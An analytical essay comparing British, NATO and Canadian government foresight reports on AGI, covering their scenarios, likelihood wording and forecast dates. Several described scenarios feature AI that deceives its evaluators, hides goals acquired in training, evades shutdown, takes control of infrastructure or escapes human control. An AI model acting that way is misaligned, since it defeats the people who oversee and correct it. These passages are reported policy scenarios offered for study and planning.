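The approach is practical for planners because officials can test whether a model can break into a computer network more easily than they could agree on whether it is AGI. They can also start work at once, because measures against today's fraud and cyberattacks should help against some later risks too. AI's uneven progress also supports the approach. By 2026, AI could outperform experts on some science questions but still failed in other areas, a pattern the Government Office for Science called "jagged".

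But breadth does matter, contrary to the argument. In the glossary of its 2023 paper, the UK government defined capability as "the range of tasks or functions" a system can perform and how well it performs them. On that definition, breadth is part of capability and can't be contrasted with it.

A system's breadth also adds to the danger. The office pointed out that more general systems are harder to test before release because nobody can try every possible use. A system that does most office work, for example, could go wrong in thousands of ways, so it needs far more testing than one that only reads X-rays.

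A broad system could also carry out a whole plan by itself. According to the office, an AI that threatened humanity would need some control over important systems such as weapons or finance, the ability to manipulate those systems, and a way to defeat people's attempts to stop it. That takes many different skills. An AI that couldn't do one step of the plan would need help from a person, who might refuse.

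The argument for setting AGI aside is good advice about what to measure, but it doesn't remove the need for forecasts. Planners still have to ask when AI will be able to run a cyberattack alone or avoid being switched off. The office listed abilities that the models of 2023 lacked, including better memory, planning and accuracy, and noted that most definitions of AGI would require them. It gave no dates for these abilities and reported no consensus on when they might emerge.

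### An existential risk that is "highly unlikely"

The 2023 paper includes British intelligence analysts' Probability Yardstick and uses several of its terms. The paper says it is "almost certain" that frontier models will become more capable over the next few years if their developers can still get data, computing power, money and skilled staff. It also says it is "highly likely" that a few companies will continue to build them. It doesn't use any of the yardstick's terms to judge whether AGI will arrive.

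The office took existential risk to mean human extinction or the collapse of society. In the paper's summary, it wrote that many experts consider such a threat from AI "highly unlikely", a term that means a 10 to 20% chance on the yardstick at the end of the paper.

The many experts presumably meant that the chance of AI destroying society was much smaller than 10 to 20%. An estimate that high would have been the most alarming statement in the paper, and the main text instead says "very low likelihood". The yardstick's term for anything up to 5% is "remote chance". The office was reporting other people's views, so it may not have intended the yardstick to apply, but a reader who looked up the phrase would reasonably conclude that it did.

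The yardstick doesn't suit this kind of risk because its lowest category covers everything from 0 to 5%. An analyst would use the same words for a 1 in 25 chance of extinction and a 1 in a million chance.

The office itself said there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat, which is as vague as the US National Intelligence Council's 2017 statement that such risks "are real".

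### How the office built the 2023 scenarios

The October 2023 paper included short versions of the first five scenarios, and the Government Office for Science promised a fuller account "shortly". That account, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), is dated January 2024 but was not published until April 2025. This was a long delay for a report on AI, and the office had warned in it that parts might soon be out of date.

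The scenarios combine five "critical uncertainties", factors that the office considered both important and hard to predict:

- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and who can use it
- how safe it is
- how widely people and businesses use it
- how far countries cooperate

The Government Office for Science later explained that it had set two extreme outcomes for each of the five factors, which made 32 possible combinations. It then checked every outcome against the others and discarded combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

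The experts voted for scenarios based on variety rather than likelihood. The office also left out mostly pleasant futures because it wanted scenarios that would give policymakers problems to solve.

The table gives the office's scores for capability and safety, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| 2023 scenario | AI by 2030 | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Free, open-source agents carry out complex plans, sometimes with harmful side effects | 5 | 1 |
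| AI disrupts the workforce | Fairly narrow systems automate work in many fields | 4 | 5 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, which criminals also use | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A large company launches what it calls an AGI | 5 | 4 |
| AI disappoints | Little progress beyond the AI of 2023 | 1 | 4 |

AGI appears in the scenario "Advanced AI on a knife edge". As 2030 approaches, a company claims to have built a system that can do almost any cognitive task without special training. Many people are sceptical, but the evidence seems to support the claim. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators can't tell whether it behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Some researchers fear it could rewrite its own code and set off the uncontrolled development of superintelligence.

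The system in this scenario is worrying whether or not it counts as AGI, which fits the office's argument. But the main worry is that nobody can test it across all its possible uses, and this undermines the argument because the problem comes directly from the system's breadth.

The scenario "AI disrupts the workforce" better illustrates the office's view. In it, specialised systems push up unemployment and poverty without anyone building AGI.

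Ministry of Defence officials contributed to the 2023 paper, so at least some people in the ministry knew of the AGI scenario eleven months before *GST 7* appeared. *GST 7* does not mention AGI in its technology chapter.

### The five scenarios of 2026

The office published its new scenarios on 15 June 2026, after working on them with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wrote in the foreword that she wanted departments to use them as "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking on the future of AI". Thirteen departments and other government bodies took part in the workshops. The report is not a statement of policy, and the scenarios leave out possible UK government responses to AI.

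The Government Office for Science kept the five uncertainties, with some changes, and added a sixth by separating job losses from the use of AI. It also grouped the scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues on current trends or accelerates.

| 2026 scenario | AI progress | AI by 2030 | Capability | Security | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | 1 | 4 | 1 |
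| Open Frontier | Slows | As in Slow Burn, but with many more developers at the frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Matches an average person at most cognitive tasks | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | As in Augmented Growth, from 2029 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2029 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The scoring scales run from low to high, although Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes them as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome. The office set the scales relative to the AI of 2026, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than anything available that year.

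In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data are in short supply and current designs reach their limits. Even so, AI writes nearly all code and performs well-defined tasks about as well as a competent human assistant. It is still poor at doing open-ended work, producing original ideas and remembering what it learns on the job. Many organisations restrict what it may do, and the economy gains little.

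In Open Frontier, AI is at the same level, but models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Both businesses and criminals benefit. Operators sometimes lose control of systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. This scenario is the clearest support in either set for the 2023 argument, because the office thought AI could escape human control even if progress slowed and AI remained well short of AGI. The scenario is fictional, so it is evidence only of what the office found plausible.

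Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have equally capable AI, which can do most of a remote worker's tasks, including projects that would take an experienced worker a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, laws, habits and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms replace staff with AI where they can, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and unemployment reaches recession levels.

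The office thinks the same AI could lead to a boom or a slump, depending on how people use it. Even an exact forecast of AI's capabilities in 2030 would therefore not be enough to predict how many people would be out of work.

In Take-Off, AI does the research to build better AI, and progress becomes extremely fast. The leading system picked up hidden goals during training and deceives the people who check it. Because the United States and China are racing each other, officials dismiss the warning signs and give the system control of critical infrastructure.

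### AGI under another description

The Government Office for Science kept its 2023 definition of AGI in the new report's glossary. By that definition, AGI exists by 2030 in the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, because AI in all three at least matches people at most cognitive tasks.

In an annex, however, the office cites a stricter definition from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, under which an AGI can perform *any* cognitive task that a human can. Only the Take-Off scenario comes close, with AI that can perform "virtually all" tasks rather than all of them. AGI therefore appears in at most one scenario under this definition, compared with three under the report's other definition.

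The office advises policymakers not to "over-fixate on the threshold of 'AGI'", partly because the term has no agreed definition, a problem its own report illustrates. But when scenarios avoid the term, a minister who asks what the government would do if AGI arrived by 2030 has to work out which ones are relevant, and two officials could give different answers.

The office wrote that AGI may come "significantly later than 2030" if today's designs prove to have fundamental limits and developers need a completely new approach. "Equally", it could come before 2030 if companies can improve and scale up current methods fast enough. "Equally" here probably means "on the other hand", not that the two outcomes have the same probability. Although the passage isn't an estimate, planners can use it to see what to watch for.

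The office was more definite about a weaker claim, that systems close to human level are "likely" to emerge in some strategically important fields within the next few years. This claim says little new about the future, because the office had already reported that AI surpassed experts in certain fields by 2026.

### Likelihoods that the office left out, and some that it didn't

The Government Office for Science says that estimating each scenario's likelihood is "outside the scope of this report". It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the full range of possible outcomes. It argues that more data or calculated probabilities can't resolve this uncertainty.

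Even so, the report contains a conditional forecast. The office placed Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy on the path where current trends continue, so anyone who accepts its analysis and expects those trends to continue should expect AGI, as the glossary defines it, by about 2030. The office didn't estimate how likely the trends are to continue, and a reader would need that estimate to make the forecast unconditional.

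The office also does not make clear which trend it meant. One of its sources was METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. According to the office, the length of tasks that AI completes about half the time grew from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling about every 3 months. But in an annex, the office gives a doubling time of about 7 months, citing research from 2025.

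A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, nearly four doublings from 12 hours. AI would be able to do tasks of that length in early 2027 at the faster pace and in spring 2028 at the slower one. The scenarios in which trends "continue" have AI doing month-long projects by 2029 or 2030, so they look cautious compared with either pace.

There are good reasons to be cautious about extrapolating METR's figures. Completing a task half the time is not good enough for most jobs, and AI is easier to train on software because software is unusually easy to check. The office made similar points and stressed that it hadn't simply extrapolated the figures. But if it assumed slower progress outside software, planners would want to know how much slower.

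The office also wrote that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", and that the Slow Burn scenario has the lowest plausible level of adoption by 2030. So it considered some futures too improbable to include, though it didn't give their probabilities.

The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability when it adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It reasoned that its strategic question was "not whether advanced AI will exist" but how the UK would use and govern it. It therefore kept the three scenarios that include AGI as the glossary defines it (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) and dropped the two in which progress slows.

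The department chose these three scenarios as the most useful for testing its policies, which doesn't mean it thought them the most likely. Its plans may still turn out much as if it had, because it won't learn from this exercise whether those plans would waste money if AI progress slowed. Another department could just as reasonably choose a different three, and the two would then plan for different futures despite their "shared baseline". Even rough likelihoods from the office would have given them a common starting point.

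### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| | 2023 set | 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Least capable AI in 2030 | Struggles with complex reasoning and usually needs close supervision | Writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity |
| Most capable AI in 2030 | Seems able to do almost any cognitive task | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Scenarios that use the term AGI | One | None |
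| Scenarios that clearly meet the glossary's definition | One | Three |
| AI with hidden goals | Evaluators can't rule it out | A fact of the story in Take-Off |
| Mostly favourable scenario | Left out on purpose | Augmented Growth |
| Experts' dates for AGI | 2025 to 2070, or never | None |

The lowest level of capability in the scenarios rose the most. In "AI disappoints", the AI of 2030 still makes factual mistakes and cannot manage many multi-step tasks. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was describing existing systems that could plan and carry out long tasks with little human help, so the scenario's AI had become implausibly weak about four years before its end date.

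The office never said how likely the "AI disappoints" scenario was, so the rapid progress since 2023 doesn't make it a failed forecast, but readers also can't tell whether that progress surprised the office. If the office had given the scenario a 5% chance in 2023, the progress would be roughly what it expected, whereas if it had given a 50% chance, readers would have good reason to ask whether it was still underestimating AI in 2026.

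The average capability score fell from 3.6 to 2.6 because the office now measures from a higher starting point, so the scores can't be compared across the two sets. For example, "Wild West" scored 3 and became Open Frontier, which scores 1, although the AI in Open Frontier is much more capable. The scores are also fairly rough. The office's list of changes says the access score for Slow Burn rose from 1 to 2, but the scenario itself gives it as 3.

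The most advanced scenario became more dangerous as well as more capable. The AGI in the 2023 scenarios scored 4 for safety and had passed its checks, while the AI in Take-Off scores 1. The score fell partly because the office merged "Advanced AI on a knife edge" with "Unpredictable advanced AI", which had scored 1 for safety.

As a result, the 2026 set has no scenario in which AI far surpasses people and stays under control. The only AI at that level is the deceptive system in Take-Off. Planners who use the set may conclude that such AI always escapes control, or that controlling it is not worth planning for, although the office argued for neither view.

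The office also changed how it described existential risk. In 2023 it reported that many experts thought this risk highly unlikely. In 2026 it listed among its key findings that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention, and it didn't repeat the experts' view. The newer wording sounds more serious but gives no likelihood, so it is hard to know whether the office had become more worried.

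Between 2023 and 2026, the scenarios became much more specific about what AI might do by 2030. Most of the 2026 scenarios include AI that meets the glossary's definition of AGI, which was an exception in 2023. But the 2026 report contains less about when AGI might arrive, because the office left out the surveys and experts' dates it had included in 2023.

### AI as a chronic risk

In 2025 the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science published the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 long-term problems that wear down the economy, national security or people's way of life. One is "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)", in the same group as cyber threats and the dominance of global technology companies. The analysis complements the National Risk Register, which covers events severe enough to need an emergency response (acute risks).

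The 2023 Register places acute risks in five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, with a pandemic in the 5 to 25% band. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* doesn't use these bands because, according to the government, the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes traditional probability-based assessments less effective. The government used workshops and its existing scenarios instead.

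This reason is sound for many of the risks on the list, because a probability applies to something that may or may not happen. Antibiotics are already losing their effect, so it makes little sense to ask how likely that is. The same is true of AI's general impact, since AI already affects jobs and crime.

But the reason doesn't apply to everything under the heading of AI. "An AI system escapes its developer's control and shuts down a national power grid within five years" is an event that officials could place in one of the Register's bands. The bands would suit it better than the Probability Yardstick because they separate a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 30 chance. The arrival of AGI is harder to place in a band because people disagree about what would count, but officials could pick a definition, as the office did in its glossary.

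AI can also affect the Register indirectly. The UK government says chronic risks make acute ones more likely, so officials could rate a major cyberattack as more likely because criminals have better AI. The public would see the higher rating, but not how much of the increase came from AI.

The analysis includes advice for organisations that want to test their own plans. In its worked example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, and companies can't hire enough specialists to defend themselves. This scenario requires nothing close to AGI. The advice also includes imagining how a scenario might develop over 20 years and beyond. AGI could easily arrive in that time, but an organisation that follows the example would have to think of adding it on its own.

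## NATO science and foresight reports

The NATO Science and Technology Organization, the Alliance's research body, published an estimate for AGI in 2020 but seems to have dropped it since. *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020) judged AGI "unlikely" within 20 years. *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, 2023) mentioned AGI several times in its appendix on AI but gave no likelihood or date. The organization's 2025 report mentioned AGI once, in a conditional sentence.

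| Report | Looks ahead to | Definition of AGI | AGI within that period? | Level for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reding and Eaton | 2040 | "Human-level generalised intelligent behaviour" | "Unlikely" | 5 |
| Reding and colleagues | 2043 | None in the AI appendix | No estimate in the AI appendix | 2 for the AI appendix |
| NATO Science and Technology Organization | 2045 | None | No estimate | 2 for the public volume |

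The American and British foresight reports whose treatment of AGI is known stop short of level 5, which requires a likelihood word.

There is more reason to expect an estimated date for artificial general intelligence in NATO's reports than in most foresight reports, because dating technologies is part of their purpose. Like the British reports, they say they can't predict the future in detail, but the 2020 and 2023 reports give expected dates for technologies from battlefield sensors to hypersonic missiles. At the launch of the 2020 report, NATO Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană said it would "guide research at NATO and our Allies".

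### "Unlikely" within 20 years

Reding and Eaton called AGI a "potentially impossible" technical challenge in their main text and "perhaps even chimeric" in their appendix on AI. In both places they added that AI systems were unlikely to reach human level within 20 years. Because they defined AGI and gave a likelihood and a deadline, people can check the estimate in 2040, though some may still disagree about which humans and which tasks count.

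It is less clear how low a probability they meant. Their tables define the scales for impact, readiness and military relevance, but not "unlikely". The word means 20 to 45% on ODNI's scale and about 25 to 35% on the British one. "Potentially impossible" suggests a lower probability.

It is also unclear who made this estimate, because the report says that AGI "is considered unlikely" without saying by whom. The report as a whole drew on a network of about 6,000 scientists, engineers and analysts, but it cites only one source for this judgement, and nothing suggests that the network was polled on it.

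Their main evidence was that more than 60 years of AI research had not produced AGI. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to turn a run of failures into a probability. It starts by treating every possible annual chance of success as equally plausible, then adjusts for the failures. After *n* years without success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). With 64 years of failure, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of AGI in the next 20 years is 20/85, or about 24%.

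So the track record supports "unlikely" but gives little support to "potentially impossible". The rule also treats 1960 and 2020 as equally promising years for AGI, although researchers had far more money and computing power by 2020. That is a reason to think 24% was too low.

*Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040* also described early signs that AI research was reaching a plateau, and concerns about another "AI winter", a period of disappointment and slow growth. OpenAI released GPT-3 three months after the report's publication, and progress sped up instead of slowing.

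Reding and Eaton selected technologies that were "likely to be realised" at a reasonable cost within 20 years. By their estimate AGI did not qualify, which probably explains why it has no row in their tables and why they don't discuss what it would mean for NATO's forces. This criterion is sensible for choosing research projects, since laboratories shouldn't spend much on things that probably won't work, but it is a poor way to choose which dangers to prepare for. If "unlikely" meant a one-in-three chance, NATO had good reason to ask what an adversary could do with AGI.

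### How NATO dates a technology

Reding and Eaton's method for the technologies they did include has four main steps:

1. They divided each field into "technology focus areas". AI has three: advanced algorithms, applied AI and human-machine symbiosis.
2. They rated how ready each area was on a nine-point scale that NASA developed. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 4, components work in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions. At level 9, the finished system has proved itself in real missions.
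3. They judged how much attention the area was getting, and whether people were still excited about it or had begun to see its limits.
4. They gave a "horizon", the year by which they expected the technology to be fully mature. In the 2023 edition, full maturity means reaching level 9.

The report uses "applied AI", for example, to mean the use of AI for jobs such as analysing data, defending networks and personalising training. It rates applied AI at readiness level 6 with a horizon of 2030. This implied that applied AI would climb the last three levels in ten years. The report's ratings are based mainly on short assessments by NATO's expert panels, other published forecasts and readiness calculators.

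Reding and Eaton explained how they rated readiness but gave no rule for converting a readiness level into a year, which is the weak point of their method. Their tables show that they didn't use a simple rule. Three areas at level 4 have different horizons: 2025 for advanced data analytics, 2030 for advanced AI algorithms and 2035 for human-machine symbiosis. Communications technology was already at level 6, yet its horizon is 2030, five years later than that of data analytics.

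These differences may be justified, since some technologies need new science and others only need money. But the date comes from someone's judgement of how fast a field will move, and readers don't see the reasoning behind it.

The dates are still useful because people can check them. Reding and Eaton gave two of their four data technologies a horizon of 2025 and the other two 2030. According to Wilton Park's *Science and technology trends* (2025), an account of an April 2025 discussion, NATO had by then taken data off its list of emerging technologies because it was "seen as mature". That fits the earlier dates fairly well, but it doesn't prove that every data system works in the field.

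AGI did not get a readiness level or a horizon, and either would have been hard to assign. The readiness scale works best when engineers know what they are building and have to make it work in increasingly difficult conditions. AGI is defined by its capabilities, and in 2020 nobody knew which design, if any, would produce them.

A horizon for AGI could also mislead planners. Level 9 requires success in real missions, which might come years after a company built the first AGI. Planners would want the earlier date as well, because an adversary might use AGI before NATO had finished testing it.

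Despite these difficulties, Reding and Eaton predicted human-machine symbiosis by 2035, a term nearly as vague as AGI. They described it as people and "cognitive machines" working together as trusted partners. The machines would need common sense, and would have to ask questions, speculate, propose options and explain their decisions. Reding and Eaton therefore expected AI to have many of the abilities people associate with AGI by then, but thought AGI itself unlikely by 2040. Both forecasts could be right, because a machine could be a useful partner without matching a person. A planner would still want to know which abilities they thought would be missing.

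### A card in place of an estimate

Dale Reding of the Office of the Chief Scientist was also the lead author of the 2023 report, which he and his colleagues described as "best considered an update" of the previous one. They kept the readiness scale but dropped the ratings of attention, which they thought added little. They also surveyed the organisation's network of experts and gave levels and dates as ranges.

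| Focus area in AI | 2020 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced algorithms, renamed "Advanced AI" | Level 4, mature by 2030 | Level 3–4, mature in 2035 or later |
| Applied AI, renamed "Applications" | Level 6, mature by 2030 | Level 5–6, mature in 2025–2030 |
| Human-machine symbiosis | Level 4, mature by 2035 | Level 3–4, mature in 2035 or later |
| Countering an enemy's AI | No separate entry | Level 3–4, mature in 2030–2035 |

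"Advanced AI" is the entry closest to AGI, because Reding and colleagues described its newest wave of research as moving "towards general artificial intelligence". Its expected date slipped by at least five years between the two editions, even though AI improved very quickly in the three years between them. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the month the report came out.

The slip may not mean that NATO's experts had become more pessimistic. The category's name had changed, and probably its scope, and a survey can produce different results from a few authors' judgement. The panels' assessments were also current only to October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

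A forecast that advanced AI will mature in "2035 or later" is much weaker than a forecast of "2030", because it is wrong only if the technology matures before 2035. It would be right whether the technology matured in 2036 or 2090. It also isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive, since advanced AI could mature without matching people at most tasks.

The paper says that language software had reached "human-level performance", which should have made AGI seem closer. It also identifies a weak signal that problems with current methods could "potentially lead to the next AI winter in 5-10 years", or between 2028 and 2033, which would delay AGI. It doesn't combine the two into a view of when AGI might arrive.

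According to the report, chips modelled on the brain "will enable" both NATO and its adversaries to follow a "path toward General AI". This is more confident than "potentially impossible", but the sentence gives no date, and the path could be very long.

The most striking mention of AGI is on a "conjecture card", a short description of a possible future meant to start a discussion or a planning game: "General AI has been achieved, with AI surpassing the capabilities of humanity." None of the nine AI cards in the 2020 report was about AGI. The new card describes superintelligence, since its AI has surpassed humans. It leaves out who built the system, when, and what happened next, so it isn't a developed scenario.

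The AI appendix leaves it unclear whether the authors still believed the 2020 estimate. If they did, "unlikely within 20 years" would now extend to 2043, a slightly stronger claim. They may have repeated it in the summary volume or the survey appendix. If they dropped it, the format was not the reason, because the AI appendix still had room for a definition and a sentence of judgement.

### One conditional sentence in 2025

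NATO announced the 2025 report on 9 April that year. In the public volume, the NATO Science and Technology Organization predicted that generative AI would transform research, then added, "If Artificial General Intelligence is developed, its effects will be even more revolutionary." This sentence is confident about AGI's effects but gives no probability or date for its development, so it doesn't indicate whether AGI is expected in the period to 2045.

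Two pages later, the Organization was more definite about quantum computing, reporting that experts suggest "reliable quantum computing capacity will be available by 2029". The forecast comes from others, and "reliable" could mean several things, but it gives planners a specific year to prepare for. The Organization could have done the same for AGI, for example by citing the January 2024 survey of AI researchers, whose 50% date of 2047 is only two years after the report's horizon.

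The main reason for the difference may be that the Organization changed what it was assigning dates to. The 2025 report is organised around six broad "macro trends", and its chart shows when each will reach "full maturity" and how much it will affect NATO. AI and quantum technology share one trend, the "Race for AI and Quantum Superiority", although the Organization considers AI much more mature. It is also unclear what it would mean for a race to mature, because there is no test for it equivalent to using a technology successfully in real missions.

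The report uses likelihood terms for other forecasts. It says chatbots' power to persuade people is "nearly certain" to become a challenge, and attacks short of open war are "highly likely" to become more common in the next 20 years. It could have rated the likelihood of AGI by 2045 in the same way, but it didn't.

The Organization took no view on AGI, which also leaves a gap in its discussion of human control. It explained that Allied militaries keep people "in the loop" because AI is still imperfect, with problems such as biased algorithms. That reason gets weaker as AI improves. If an AGI made fewer mistakes than officers, NATO would need other reasons to keep people in charge, such as legal responsibility or the danger of being unable to stop a system with its own aims. A 20-year outlook is a good place to start that debate, and how soon NATO needs to settle it depends on when AGI might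 arrive.

The second volume contains classified recommendations, so NATO's leaders may have received a judgement on AGI that the public hasn't seen. Secrecy probably isn't the whole explanation, because the Organization published its estimate in 2020.

### The Strategic Foresight Analysis

NATO's other long-range series, the Strategic Foresight Analysis, surveys the future security environment. It is produced by Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that prepares the Alliance's forces for the future. It is unclear whether either of the two latest editions discusses AGI, so their levels are also unclear.

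In the analysis's article on AI, NATO Allied Command Transformation wrote that AI offers "a prime advantage" to countries that build it into their military systems. It also expected combinations of AI with robotics, quantum technology and biotechnology to lead to major discoveries. These claims are about AI in general and would be at level 1.

The article takes its list of the main features of future military technology from the Science and Technology Organization, so the two bodies' views aren't independent. The Organization's 2025 report in turn cites the summary of Allied Command Transformation's first Allied Foresight Conference, but does so on the subject of cyber conflict. It is unclear whether the 2025 conference changed either body's view of AGI.

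### Technology as an outside force

*A Critical View Of NATO’s Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* criticizes the 2025 report for its "deterministic view of technological change". It argues that the report treats innovation as an external force acting on world politics, when technology, culture, politics and institutions shape one another. Its examples are about existing AI. Public distrust of autonomous systems, or a conflict with European privacy law, could stop an army from using a system that works well.

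The criticism is only partly fair, because the Organization clearly didn't think that technology develops by itself. It wrote that geopolitical competition "will fuel future S&T development", and it discussed how Chinese spending on universities could affect who leads in AI.

The charge fits the sentence on AGI much better. "If Artificial General Intelligence is developed" leaves out who would develop it and whether anyone could speed it up, slow it down or stop it. AGI's arrival depends heavily on people's choices, because the most advanced models need enormous amounts of money, electricity and specialised chips. Many of the leading developers are in the United States, and the machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands. NATO's members therefore have more influence over when AGI arrives than almost any other group of countries.

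Determinism doesn't explain why the 2025 report gives no date for AGI, though. Someone who believes technology follows its own course should find it easier to forecast, because they have fewer human decisions to predict. The readiness scale, on which each technology advances towards level 9 unless something stops it, is arguably the most deterministic part of the series, and the dates came from it.

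A forecaster who takes the criticism seriously could still estimate when AGI will arrive, but the estimate would have to depend on what governments do. For example, a NATO report could say that AGI is likely by 2045 if governments let companies build as fast as they can, and unlikely by then if the major powers agree to limit the largest training runs. Allied leaders could use this more easily than a single date because they have some influence over which condition comes true.

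## Canadian and European Union foresight

In March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop on what AI could mean for national security by 2030. The two researchers who wrote it up concluded that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They didn't estimate how likely that was, and their account doesn't mention asking the participants to estimate it.

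Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, collected likelihood ratings for 35 possible disruptions. One was about AI, but none was about AGI. It is unclear how the European Union's foresight reports treat AGI.

### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

The Privy Council Office partnered with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), an independent think tank that has received money from the Canadian government. About 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies, met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Readers of the published account therefore can't tell whether a remark came from an intelligence official or someone from an AI company.

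Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, published in 2026, describe how they built the scenarios. They started from three uncertainties:

- how capable AI will be in 2030, with five levels from "barely more advanced than today" to superintelligence
- whether people will be able to control it reliably
- whether many developers, two rivals or a single one will be at the frontier

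These give 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3), from which they picked five.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who controls it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Many companies | Criminals and terrorists misuse it |
| Precarious Precipice | Beats people at many computer tasks but falls short of AGI | Many companies and states | People gradually lose their say in decisions |
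| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Two or more companies or states | War between them |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | One company or state | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Superintelligence | Nobody | Human extinction |

Superintelligence appears in three of the five scenarios because the researchers deliberately favoured extreme ones, which are harder to handle and which governments have mostly neglected.

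Cass-Beggs and da Mota defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human proficiency in "most or all relevant cognitive capabilities". None of their scenarios stops at that level, because they expected AGI to be a brief stage. They reasoned that a developer with one system as good as a human expert could run many copies day and night at high speed and set them to work on better AI, so superintelligence would follow almost at once.

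That is a big assumption, because the copies would need chips and electricity, and some research depends on experiments that take months no matter how many researchers there are. Two of the UK Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios have AI at about human level in 2030 without such an explosion. The Canadian scenarios don't cover that case, in which AGI exists and the main problems are unemployment and dependence on a few suppliers.

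Still, anything superintelligent is at least an AGI, so the workshop report is at level 4, meaning it develops AGI in a scenario.

### Whose finding it is

The document is a report on a co-hosted workshop. It is not a Canadian government assessment and doesn't commit the Privy Council Office to a view of AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and say the report isn't meant to be authoritative. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final text doesn't necessarily reflect their views or their employers', and CIGI attributes the opinions to the two researchers alone.

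Intelligence analysts at the Privy Council Office wrote the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023), which calls the future of AI "highly uncertain" and describes "a likelihood of unexpected and unintended leaps in capability", without indicating how likely they are. It is unclear whether the inventory discusses AGI, but it has the official standing that the workshop report lacks.

The workshop may also have contributed little to the main finding. Its scenarios, all set in 2030, were adapted from a background paper that participants received beforehand. In three of the five, superintelligence had arrived by then, and participants had to discuss what would follow. An appendix summarising their discussion gives no date for AGI. Its closest equivalent to the main finding is that preparation should begin at once, whichever scenario comes true.

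Some participants wanted something closer to a forecast. They asked for as much warning as possible and for international monitoring of what AI can do. One asked which "objective measures and milestones" governments should track.

One account of the exercise has already dropped a caveat. In a policy paper published in August, the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) wrote that the exercise had "concluded governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years". The original finding was about "the possibility of" such systems. Without those words, and with the Privy Council Office as the only government body named, a reader could easily take the sentence as an official Canadian forecast that AGI will arrive by about 2030.

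### A date without a probability

Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose 2030 for convenience. They note that choosing 2027 or 2035 instead would only have changed the probability of each capability level. So they clearly had a probability distribution in mind, at least as an idea, but they didn't put figures on it.

They did think AGI could come very soon, "possibly as little as 1–2 years" away. They cite AI companies that claimed to be on track for it by 2027, but warn that companies have reasons to exaggerate. They add that similar dates are plausible according to former insiders, prediction markets and independent experts. This is reasonable evidence that the possibility deserves attention, though most of it is other people's opinion, and some of those people have probably influenced one another.

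The researchers do call a stall in AI progress "unlikely" and human control of a superintelligence "highly unlikely", at least if the superintelligence arrives soon. They say they included the two scenarios with such control because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. Together with the 2030 date, this implies that if superintelligence arrives by 2030, probably nobody will be able to control it. That claim is more alarming than the main finding, but readers have to infer it from remarks about how the scenarios were chosen.

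The report's only percentage for AGI is hypothetical. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence in the next five years were only 5%, it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plans. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year. On the American scale, 5% falls on the border between "remote" and "very unlikely".

The argument works well for modest measures. Governments routinely prepare for disasters less likely than that, and it takes little effort to write an emergency plan or keep important records in a form that doesn't depend on computers. The argument works less well for the drastic measures on the researchers' list, such as preventing anyone in the world from developing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Such a ban could delay new medicines and would require China and the United States to inspect each other's data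 centres. Whether it is justified depends heavily on whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

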